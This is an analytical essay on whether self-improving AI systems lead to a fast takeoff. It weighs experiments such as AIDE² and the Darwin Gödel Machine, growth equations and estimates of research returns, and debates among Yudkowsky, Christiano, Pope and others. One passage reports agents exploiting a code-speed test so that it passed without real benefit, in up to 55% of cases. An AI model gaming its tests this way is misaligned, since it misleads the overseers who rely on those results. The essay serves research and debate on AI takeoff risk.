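Srikanth and colleagues, at the company Weco AI, compared their system with a tougher baseline, an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The system, AIDE², improves agents that do AI research. An agent proposes a change to another agent's code. The modified agent then works on a set of research tasks, with a fixed dollar budget for each, and the system keeps the change only if the results on hidden data beat the best so far. In eight days it tried 99 changes and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared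 with 0.749 for the engineers' agent.

The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject not used in the selection. One of its changes was to stop including its whole work history in every prompt. This made prompts about fifty times shorter on two of the benchmarks, which left more of the budget for trying things. But the result varied between runs, and of two further runs, one kept only two changes and the other only four.

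In the main run, the engineers' agent proposed all 99 changes, so the run was not recursive in Sunehag's sense, despite the paper's title. However good the new agents became, they contributed only the code for the next edit.

The researchers therefore added an *ignition test*. They had the best agent from the first 50 steps propose the changes in three new runs, and the engineers' agent propose them in three others. The final scores averaged 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent got near its final score after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40, so the self-improved agent may have found improvements faster. But three runs each are too few to tell, and the researchers call the result inconclusive.

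These 2026 systems go beyond the Darwin Gödel Machine in two respects. *Hyperagents* can improve the part of itself that makes improvements, in ways that carry over to a new subject, and AIDE² outperformed a strong agent built by people. Neither has shown gains that keep growing from one generation to the next.

### What would an equal comparison look like?

None of these experiments compares a self-modifying system with an ordinary network given the same computing power for further training. The table lists the closest comparison in each.

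| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizers | The weights of the learning rule | Architecture, tasks, selection contest | Adam on the same tasks, ignoring the cost of training the optimizers |
| SEAL | Training material, some settings | Gradient descent | The same model before practice |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its harness | Language model, tests, selection rules | The original agent making every change |
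| *Hyperagents* | Its harness and its improver | Language model, tests, selection rules | The original improver with the same number of attempts |
| AIDE² | The harness of a research agent | Language models, tests, selection rules | The engineers' agent with the same budget per task |

The systems in the last three rows rely on an ordinary network for most of their reasoning. In each case, researchers took a language model that ordinary training had already made capable and let an agent rewrite the code around it. The results therefore show that self-modification can add something to ordinary training, but they can't show that it would do better as a replacement.

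An equal budget per task also leaves out the cost of the search. Suppose a search costs as much as 1,000 research tasks and produces an agent that does each task for 10% less. The savings cover the cost of the search after 10,000 tasks, so the search saves money for a company that runs millions of tasks but not for someone who runs 500. In AIDE²'s case, the human work is just as hard to count. Its eight days are compared with two years of human work, but those two years produced the agent that proposed the changes.

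### Why do the gains level off?

A model can learn from its own answers only if it can tell the better ones from the worse ones. Researchers call a model's advantage at checking answers over producing them the *generation–verification gap*, and measure it by how much the answers improve when the model keeps only those it rates highly.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and, when it checks its work, detects 30 of its 40 mistakes. It retries those 30 questions until an answer passes the check, then trains on every answer that passed. If each round fixes half of the remaining mistakes it can detect, its score rises from 60 to 75, then to 82.5 and 86.25, approaching 90. The other 10 mistakes pass every check, so further training reinforces them, and the score can't exceed 90 unless the model gets better at checking.

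The gap can even be negative, which means that a model's own selection makes its answers worse. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured the gap on school mathematics problems for language models of many sizes. For one model with 14 billion weights, the relative gap was about −6% with one checking method and about 2% with another. For the smallest model in the same family, with half a billion weights, the gap was zero or slightly negative with every method.

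The method in *Self-rewarding language models* depends heavily on this gap, because the model scores its own answers and then trains to produce more like the best ones. Zweiger and colleagues consider such methods fundamentally limited by the model's current ability to judge, and prefer to have models learn from outside material. The limit is probably not permanent, since training might also improve the model's judgment, as Byrnes expects of more capable systems. But if a model can't detect a mistake, it has no obvious way to detect that its judgment is wrong.

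A reliable outside test removes this problem, but SEAL's improvement still levelled off when it had reference answers to check against. Such systems may run out of useful changes they can make. A better harness can give a language model clearer information or more attempts, but it can't add much to what the model knows. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine, and suggest that later versions might rewrite the training script to update the model itself. They didn't try this because of the computing power it would need.

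Small improvements are also harder to detect. If an agent's score varies by 0.02 from one run to the next, a test can easily miss a real gain of 0.005 or pass a worse agent that scored well by chance. In AIDE², that agent would become the starting point for later changes, so one bad comparison could set back the whole search. Averaging over more runs reduces the noise, but every round then takes more compute as the gains shrink.

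Another risk with outside tests is that a system may learn to do well on the test without doing the job well. Srikanth and colleagues checked for this with agents that wrote faster code for graphics chips, where code can look fast in isolation but bring no benefit in a real training run. The rate of exploiting the test fell from 55% of cases for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Selecting on hidden data may have helped, though the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

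Nobody can yet predict where a particular loop will level off. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the dynamics of recursive self-improvement as poorly understood, and proposes looking for scaling laws that would let researchers predict a plateau from a loop's early rounds. Without such laws, a few good rounds are weak evidence of how far a system will improve.

### Has ordinary training already won?

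Pope thinks the record of these methods is evidence against a sudden jump. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) lists eleven approaches researchers had already tried, many of which sound like the start of an intelligence explosion. They include networks that edit their own weights, learned optimizers that optimize themselves, evolved architectures, and language models that rewrite their own training data. "Mostly, these don't work very well", Pope writes. On this view, current methods lead because they have given the best results, despite a lot of effort to find alternatives.

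Pope applies the same argument to systems that learn while they run. Yudkowsky had said that AlphaGo's successors surpassed people without getting smarter as they ran, which suggested that systems that do might advance faster still. Pope answers that DeepMind could have programmed AlphaGo Zero to update its weights during a game. Other researchers do build networks that learn continuously, and these aren't massively more efficient at learning from data. Pope concludes that no single improvement of this kind would suddenly produce many new abilities.

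The later experiments partly support Pope. Self-modification did not replace ordinary training in any of them, and the agents that rewrite their own code depend on that training. Self-modification produced useful gains, but most were of a size that good engineering also produces. The model that edited its own weights in Fan and colleagues' test also fits this pattern.

But "don't work very well" is too harsh for some of the list. Pope mentions that one item, which combines reinforcement learning with a model rewriting its own training data, is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, arguably the leading alignment method for language models at the time. *From AGI to ASI* suggests that frontier models may already be improving through data they generate. In these cases the idea became part of ordinary training, since the model helps write the data and gradient descent still adjusts the weights. This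 agrees with Pope's observation that new methods that work usually fit in with existing ones.

Past failures also can't rule out a later success, a point Hall had already made about the bootstrap fallacy. Deep learning, for example, was still losing to other methods in 2003, so its record then would have been a poor guide to its later success.

Self-editing programs have also gone from impractical to workable, though on a smaller scale. Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine in 2003, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one found a feasible way to implement it until powerful language-model agents arrived. The Darwin Gödel Machine appeared two years after Pope's list. With a stronger language model, the inconclusive ignition test might clearly succeed, even without any new idea about self-modification.

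This reply to Pope seems right, but it gives little support to the belief that self-modifying systems will surpass neural networks. Self-editing became practical because ordinary training produced networks that could write good code. If the next attempt works much better, the most likely reason is that it uses a better network of the same kind.

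## When does feedback explode, and when does it level off?

The experiments followed feedback loops for a couple of hundred rounds at most. To work out where such a loop would lead if it kept going, researchers usually start from this equation:

dI/dt = kI^p

Here I is ability, and dI/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k sets the initial speed. The *returns exponent* p measures how strongly present ability speeds up further improvement: doubling I multiplies the speed by 2^p. With p = 0, ability doesn't speed up further improvement, so it grows in a straight line. With p = 1, it grows at a constant percentage rate, like the reinvested bond.

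The equation has no term for whether the system edits its own code, trains a successor or helps human engineers. In this model, those differences matter only if they change k or p.

### How long does each doubling take?

Growth from 2 to 4 is twice as large an increase as growth from 1 to 2, but at every matching point the system is twice as capable, so it improves 2^p times as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 2/2^p = 2^(1−p) times as long as the first. The same ratio holds between each later doubling and the one before it.

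With p = 0.8 the ratio is about 1.15, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. With p = 1.2 it is about 0.87, so each takes 13% less time. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 75 years | 2,470 years | No limit |
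| 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | 101 years | No limit |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years | No limit |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | 50% shorter | Just under 2 years | Just under 2 years | 2 years |

When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time. For p = 1.2, the total is 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7, times the first doubling time. Mathematicians call the point where the curve reaches infinity a *singularity*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field expects real ability to become infinite. Some limit that the equation leaves out would have to slow the growth first, though the equation could still describe much of the rise before then.

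The exponent p can easily matter more than whether a system edits itself. Suppose a self-editing program and an ordinary network start out equally able. The program has p = 0.5 and first doubles its ability in one month. Engineers use each network to help build the next, with p = 1, so the networks' ability doubles every six months. The program leads for about four and a half years, but each of its doublings takes longer than the last, and the tenth takes almost two years. The networks overtake it before either has improved a thousandfold.

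Human history suggests that p can be high even if nobody edits a brain. As Ord recounts, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. A plausible reason is that more people have more ideas, and better ideas let the land feed more people. The pattern ended in the twentieth century, when population growth slowed, so its long duration didn't mean that the acceleration would continue.

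### How narrow is the keyhole?

The equation partly supports Yudkowsky's claim that the path between stalling and blowing up is very narrow. Growth stays at a constant percentage rate only if p is exactly 1, a condition economists call a "knife-edge".

But over ten doublings, it makes little difference whether p is slightly above or slightly below 1. If the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes 14 years with p = 0.9 and 7.5 years with p = 1.1. The two cases diverge dramatically only if the equation holds over a much wider range of ability.

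A system with p slightly below 1 also keeps improving. With p = 0.8, ability eventually grows as the fifth power of time, so the system gains more each year even as its percentage growth falls. Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison is misleading here, because the number of neutrons falls when a reaction is dying out, while an AI that finds improvements more slowly still keeps the ones it has.

In 2008 Phil Goetz, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays, raised another difficulty. Yudkowsky had said that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff, so Goetz asked how he could know that the returns were unlikely to be just right for a gradual one. Yudkowsky answered that we can estimate how small a target the Earth is for an asteroid without predicting the asteroid's exact path. He thought an AI would probably improve either so slowly that it seemed stuck or so fast that it seemed to explode,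 because most possible speeds are far from the human timescale.

This version is better because it concerns clock time rather than an exact value of p. Even so, a wide range of exponents, from 0.8 to 2 in the table, gives a thousandfold improvement in 2 to 20 years. The starting speed is also not a random draw from all possible speeds, because people do most of the work when the loop begins, so it starts at a human pace. An asteroid has no particular reason to start near the Earth.

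Yudkowsky could reply that the pace will jump once AI systems take over the work. Such a jump would be a change in k, and it could produce a fast takeoff for a wide range of exponents. If the first doubling took a week instead of a year, a system with p = 0.8 would improve a thousandfold in 20 weeks, even though each doubling took longer than the last.

### Logarithmic returns

Goetz mainly objected that knowledge compounds only when people keep applying it to new fields. Within one field, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, he thought returns were logarithmic, meaning that each further step of the same size takes several times as much work as the last. An AI that kept studying how to improve itself would be working in one field, so its progress would soon slow down.

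Suppose each extra point of ability takes ten times as much work as the one before, with 10 units needed for the second point, 100 for the third and 1,000 for the fourth. If an AI does one unit of work a day for each point it has, these steps take 10, 50 and 333 days. Its progress slows sharply even though it works faster after each step.

Yudkowsky thought the historical evidence had nearly ruled out a law of diminishing returns, and asked what else could hold an AI back. He suggested that bureaucracy and conflicting incentives might slow human economies, but that an AI wouldn't have those problems, or could remove them. He also argued that logarithmic returns were typical of crude search. Chess programs of the time needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in skill, while people seemed to make steady gains from steady practice because they noticed patterns instead of searching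 through moves.

This doesn't really answer Goetz, whose objection *was* a law of diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's main historical evidence came from the evolution of brains, but research within a single industry seems a closer comparison, and the record there favours Goetz. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite studies of industries from farming to semiconductors in which steady progress required ever more research.

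Yet logarithmic returns don't by themselves rule out an explosion, because whether returns are logarithmic depends on how one measures ability. A chess rating, for example, is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of winning. Ord points out that the same progress in chess programs can therefore look linear in ratings and exponential in odds.

Suppose instead that, in the example of rising work, each extra point makes the AI ten times as productive at research. The second point still takes 10 days, but the third now takes 100/10 = 10 days and the fourth 1,000/100 = 10 days. Progress is steady even though returns to work are still logarithmic. It would accelerate if each point made the AI twenty times as productive. To predict what a loop will do, we need to compare how much harder the next improvement is with how much extra research the last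 one makes possible.

### Returns to software research

Researchers have tried to make this comparison for AI software. They usually measure the software's efficiency, meaning how little computing power it needs to reach a given level of performance, because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the comparison using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input doubles.

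The threshold is r = 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research and run on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r = 1, the next doubling of efficiency needs twice as much research, so the doubled workforce finishes it in the same time as the last one. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research, so it comes sooner. As long as twice as many researchers do twice as much research, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

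To relate r to the exponent p, we need an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ sets the overall pace. The number λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. If the researchers are AI systems on a fixed stock of chips, L is proportional to A. The right-hand side is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so p = 1 + λ − β. Since r = λ/β, this gives

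p = 1 + β(r − 1)

So p and r pass 1 together but usually differ elsewhere. With r = 1.2, p is 1.2 if β = 1 and only 1.1 if β = 0.5. (Confusingly, Ord uses the letter r for the exponent that is p here.)

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It gives about a 60% chance that progress will accelerate further after an initial speed-up from automating AI research. If doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, an r of 1.2 means each doubling takes 11% less time than the last. With an r of 3.6, each takes 39% less time and progress explodes. With an r of 0.4, each takes nearly three times as long as the last and progress quickly stalls.

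Their estimate of the initial speed-up may matter just as much. They expect automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. A common estimate is that efficiency has tripled each year, or doubled about every seven and a half months. At eight times that pace, it would double in about four weeks. Ten doublings would then take six months with r = 1.2, under ten months with r = 1, and just under two years with r = 0.8. Without the speed-up, even r = 1.2 would need about four years.

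These rough calculations leave out any upper limit on efficiency. In their own model, Davidson and Houlden assume that returns get worse as software approaches the most efficient possible design, so even an explosion eventually slows down.

### How good are the estimates of r?

The data for estimating r are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the research input. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was very large.

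Counting papers on language also misses useful work from other fields, such as the computer vision research that contributed much to the way transformers connect their layers. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies misses academic research. Since academic resources have probably grown more slowly, including them might raise the estimate of r. For output, researchers have little more than an average rate of progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant.

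Jones's equation may also fail when research speeds up dramatically. He designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply the number of researchers by thousands. The equation sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so with enough of them it predicts enormous progress in five minutes, even though some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It also treats making AI systems smarter as equivalent to running more of them. But unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably contribute little to AI research, while a few much smarter systems might contribute a great deal.

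Limited computing power could more directly prevent an explosion. AI systems that do research need chips for experiments as well as for their own thinking, and more efficient software doesn't increase the number of experiments proportionally. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power makes up about two thirds of the research input and human labour about one third. Under a standard economic formula, eight times as many researchers with the same chips for experiments would then do only twice as much research (8^(1/3) = 2). That cuts the effective r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates of r below 1.

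Before this correction, their figures for OpenAI put r close to 1. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, computing power at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Weighting computing power by two thirds and staff by one third gives a combined growth rate of 1.15, so r is about 1.1/1.15 = 0.96. The correction lowers it to 0.32.

The formula could still overestimate the feedback. If new ideas strictly require experiments, extra researchers eventually add nothing, and the loop fails whatever r is. The formula could instead underestimate the feedback if better researchers learn much more from each experiment. Davidson and Houlden also adjusted for limited computing power and for AI becoming smarter, and still reached a median above 1.

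A critical reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* complained that many such inputs are guesses. For example, half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies. The reader worried that the formal presentation would make the forecast look better supported than it is. That concern seems fair for the 60% figure, which would change a good deal with a different allowance for experiments.

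### What would make acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much each gain in AI ability adds to research. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as acceleration that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or chips. In their feedback loop, research makes AI software more efficient, greater efficiency makes the models more able, and more able models increase the amount of research.

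The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1. For example, elasticities of 1, 2 and 0.4 multiply to 0.8, so a 1% gain in efficiency would produce a further gain of only 0.8% after one pass round the loop, too little to keep the acceleration going.

Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They assume that doubling research inputs doubles efficiency (an elasticity of 1), since both have roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%, because 4.5 such increases roughly double the amount of research, which is enough to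 double efficiency again.

This also shows how Goetz could be right that returns are logarithmic but wrong about what follows. Each point on the index takes a fixed percentage increase in efficiency, which makes the returns logarithmic, but the loop can still explode if each point adds enough to research.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which dates from February 2025, when it was not clear that AI helped engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive, which is about what sixteen successive gains of 9% would produce.

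That 9% could be too high, because the engineers probably overestimated their gains, and because faster engineers don't produce proportionally more research if experiments are also scarce. If labour is only a third of the research input, making it four times as productive raises total research by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% a point. The 9% could also be too low for recent progress, because it is an average over 16 points. If all the gain came in the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19% a point, or 6% after correcting for labour's share. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

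A loop below the threshold still adds to growth. At 9% a point, the three elasticities multiply to about 0.56. An outside input that would have raised efficiency by 1% leads to a further 0.56%, then about 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. Progress is more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it doesn't explode.

A loop above the threshold could also fall back below it. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed by 45%. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total by 49.5%, and no improvement to that stage can reduce it by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a *growth spurt*. They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making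 existing programs run faster, but some of the limits there are close. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed.

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent algorithms have brought larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would bring no benefit until a company had enough chips to use them. Companies can buy those chips with revenue from more capable AI, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because building factories and data centres takes longer than writing software.

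### How short can each round get?

In the equation dI/dt = kI^p, improvement is continuous, and every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real improvement comes in rounds, and a better AI cannot contribute until it exists. The time one round takes is the *generation time*. Ord shows that including it in the model makes a singularity much harder to reach.

If p = 2, ability starts at 1 and k = 1 per year, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If the system instead improves only once a year, each time adding the square of its current ability, its ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite every year, because a fixed generation time allows only finitely many rounds before any given date, however much each round adds.

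Growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. Yudkowsky's imaginary chip engineers meet this condition, because each of their rounds takes half as long as the last. But suppose the nth round takes 12/n months, so that the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The rounds still shrink towards zero, but the first ten take about 2.9 years, the first thousand take about seven and a half years, and the total grows without limit. There is then no singularity, however much each round adds.

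Ord proves that ability reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Gaining even one point per round is therefore enough if the rounds get shorter fast enough, but very large gains can't make up for rounds that stay too long.

Ord also finds growth without a singularity in a continuous case that falls between p = 1 and any higher value of p. If dI/dt = I log(I), ability grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. With suitable units, it could square each year, going from 10 to 100, 10,000, 100 million and 10^16. This might happen if the number of AI researchers grew in proportion to I and each also became slightly more productive as the others shared more ideas. This kind of growth is a narrow case in continuous equations, but it becomes the usual result when improvement comes in rounds,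 because it needs only large enough gains per round and a generation time that doesn't shrink toward zero.

A rising growth rate is weaker evidence of an explosion than it looks. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never reach infinity if that pattern continued. Predicting whether growth will explode always requires assumptions about what happens after the data end. Some measures can also reach infinity without an explosion in ability. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails once every 100 tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9% right fails once every 1,000. At 100%, the average gap between failures is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at those tasks.

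Rounds of direct self-modification can be very short, but the shortest change only a small part of the system. Ord thinks an agent is very unlikely to improve without limit by redesigning the code around its language model while the model stays the same. Results from the self-editing agents tested so far are consistent with this.

For ordinary networks, the length of a training run can set the minimum time between generations. Suppose each new model takes 16 weeks of research and then 8 weeks of training. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from 24 weeks to 9.6. Even if research becomes instantaneous, the cycle still takes 8 weeks, only three times as fast as before. More efficient training could shorten the run, but developers may prefer to use the savings to train a more capable model. Experiments that need their own training runs would lengthen the cycle again.

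A minimum generation time prevents a singularity but not a fast takeoff. With 8-week rounds, there are 6.5 rounds a year. If each round doubled the model's efficiency, efficiency would grow about 90-fold in a year. If a shortage of chips for experiments held each gain to 10%, efficiency would less than double in that time.

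## Does the case for a fast takeoff depend on the intuition?

Growth equations take no account of whether a system edits itself, but many people who expect a fast takeoff began with a picture of one that does. The idea that self-improving machines will bring a sudden break in history has had plenty of defenders. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects it, counts Good, Bostrom and David Chalmers among them. The contrast with neural networks is rarely an explicit step in the argument. A version that included it would go like this:

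1. An AI of a certain kind can improve itself.
2. Ordinary neural networks cannot.
3. So this AI will improve faster than ordinary neural networks do.
4. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and this continues until the AI is far beyond human ability.
5. Each round of improvement takes little time.
6. So takeoff will last days to months.

The second premise, the uniqueness assumption, supports the claim that the AI will improve faster than ordinary networks, but the case for a fast takeoff doesn't need that claim. If the gains keep growing and the rounds are short, takeoff will be fast even if every other system can improve itself too. The assumption could also be true without takeoff being fast. Suppose only one kind of AI can improve itself, but each round takes a year and makes it 20% more capable. It would need about 38 years to become a thousand times as capable.

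The assumption would also explain why no explosion has happened yet. People have used computers to design better computers for decades, and networks have learned from their own mistakes for about as long. If none of this counts as self-improvement, we can't use it to predict what the first self-improving AI will do. Without the assumption, this history is evidence about what to expect, and anyone who expects a fast takeoff has to explain what will be different next time.

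### Should deep learning have lowered expectations?

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, argued in 2023 that people who had expected a fast takeoff because of seed AI should now consider it less likely. A large network is poorly suited to rewriting itself as a seed AI would, because its weights don't necessarily divide into parts with separate purposes. DragonGod thought a network might eventually rewrite itself this way, but only long after AI had become dangerous or transformed the world.

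DragonGod accepted that networks would help build better networks, for example by designing architectures or training successors. But training a leading model costs tens of millions to billions of dollars, so each round of improvement would be expensive, whereas a seed AI would only have to edit its code.

A reader objected that the weights are more like compiled code, which machines run and people seldom read. The source code of a deep learning system defines the architecture, collects the data and runs the training. That code is readable, and an AI could improve it. DragonGod doubted that improving it would gain much. Another reader answered that the human brain learns from far less data and energy than neural networks do, so large gains must be possible with some method, even if not with deep learning.

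DragonGod also argued that even a working seed AI would gain less than people imagined, because the computing power needed to solve most interesting problems grows faster than the size of the problem. If doubling the size takes eight times as much computing power, a thousand times as much is enough only for a problem ten times as large. Better algorithms can't always help. For example, mathematicians have proved a limit on how quickly any program can sort a long list by comparing its items.

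This second argument is weaker. The limit on sorting concerns how the running time grows as the list gets longer, so a programmer might still make a slow sorting program a thousand times faster. Small gains can also have large effects. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will succeed about 90% of the time. DragonGod also conceded that ability could still grow quickly if computing power did.

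LessWrong's wiki had called recursive self-improvement the driving force behind the intelligence explosion, yet many people seemed to have dropped that reason and kept the conclusion. DragonGod quoted a story of Yudkowsky's about someone who wants a million-dollar laptop because it is shiny. The buyer later decides to spend the money on giving laptops to people who have none, and concludes that the best way to do so is to buy the million-dollar laptop.

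The more someone's belief in a fast takeoff rested on seed AI, the further it should fall. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 60% chance, with 50 points coming from seed AI and 10 from other routes. If deep learning makes the seed AI route half as likely and doesn't affect the others, the total should fall to 35%. If only 10 of the 60 points came from seed AI, the total should fall to 55%.

Yudkowsky seems to have come to rely less on seed AI. In 2008 he called recursive self-improvement the biggest contribution to a hard takeoff, though far from the only one. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he called it "only one input" into the broader question of how an AI's power grows with more resources and further optimisation.

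Soares and Bensinger go further and say that deep learning has not seriously weakened the argument. They call recursive self-improvement a conservative way to show that AI could far exceed people, and point out that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, far exceeded people at its games without recursive self-improvement. They also think the first general AI might be too messy to improve itself but could still develop devastating technology, such as nanotechnology, before it understood its own workings.

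This answers DragonGod only in part. AlphaZero is good evidence that AI can exceed human ability, but it learned games whose rules determine who won, and few problems in science can be checked that way. If self-improvement isn't what will make AI advance rapidly in general, the case for a fast takeoff has to identify something else that will.

### Is there a threshold?

Paul Christiano replied to Soares and Bensinger that they had still missed part of the disagreement. He sees improving AI as one of the many jobs that people do. He expects AI to overtake people at this job at roughly the same time as at others, perhaps after it has already overtaken them at 15% to 60% of all tasks (figures he described as made up). Even within AI research, he expects machines to take over some parts while people go on doing the rest, so progress would speed up over years.

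The table shows how such a handover could affect the pace of research if the tasks are done one after another and people do their share at the usual speed.

| Share of the work that AI does | Speed of research if AI works 20 times as fast as people | Speed if AI works 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 17 | 91 |
| 100% | 20 | 1,000 |

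If AI is 20 times as fast as people, handing over the last 1% of the work makes little difference, so there is no threshold. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, handing over the last 1% makes research eleven times faster. Christiano's picture therefore allows for something close to a threshold if AI becomes enormously faster than people while still depending on them.

Christiano contrasted this with a view he attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky, in which an early AI improves some parts of its own design but soon runs out of gains because it can't improve the parts people made. Then a single innovation makes each improvement lead to more than one further improvement. After that the AI no longer needs people, and takeoff is very short. Christiano thought improvements would start to multiply this way well before takeoff, but slowly at first, so that one could forecast takeoff from the pace of progress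 while people still did most of the research.

The two views predict different amounts of warning. Christiano expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, and probably about a trillion. If a threshold separates weak systems from explosive ones, there might be much less warning.

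Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers the same disagreement. Christiano argued in 2018 that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that "before" might mean a month. People took about 10,000 years to get from being mediocre at improving their mental systems to being barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary timescale.

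Astral Codex Ten doubted that the ability to do AI research would be all or nothing. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but need a brilliant professor for a few problems, so there must be levels of ability at which an AI could do two thirds of the research but not the rest. Yudkowsky's view requires that AI pass through all those levels within days or that most of them bring no benefit, and either claim would need specific evidence.

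Soares replied to Christiano by giving up most of the connection between fast takeoff and self-improvement. In his view, the threshold that matters is the first one reached, either the one that humans crossed and chimpanzees didn't or the one for recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement would be easier for a clean design than for a huge opaque network, so it might arrive too late to matter. Soares also guessed that he or Yudkowsky had confused the two thresholds in the past.

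The case for a threshold then depends largely on the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. It took about seven million years for something like a chimpanzee to evolve into people who build rockets. An Astral Codex Ten post matches the 500 million years since the Cambrian period, when many kinds of animal first appeared, to the history of AI since 1955. On that scale, which the post calls very forced, the step from chimpanzee to human takes about one year.

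Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a few simple changes could have made them much better at both. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. Adding one would sharply increase sales, but few companies make that mistake. AI developers look for changes that would make their systems more useful, so they are less likely than evolution to miss such a large one. Yudkowsky agreed that this should alter the curve, but not that it would make the curve smooth.

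Christiano's reply seems strong, though it only makes a sudden jump less likely and doesn't rule one out. He gave a fast takeoff, by his own economic test, about a one in three chance. In any case, the human example doesn't support the uniqueness assumption, because the changes between chimpanzees and people happened without anyone editing a brain.

### A sudden takeoff from a new method

Steven Byrnes expects one of the most abrupt takeoffs that anyone still predicts. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different method, closer to the human brain, will reach it with very little warning.

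The main evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which Byrnes regards as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out random. The human genome is small, so the design can't be extremely complicated. Yet humans used that same design, without modification, to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any direct connection with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers haven't found yet.

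Byrnes expects that once they find it, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train an AI to human level. That would take a thousandth of the computing power used to train a leading language model in 2022. He thinks going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, the same progress takes millions of person-years.

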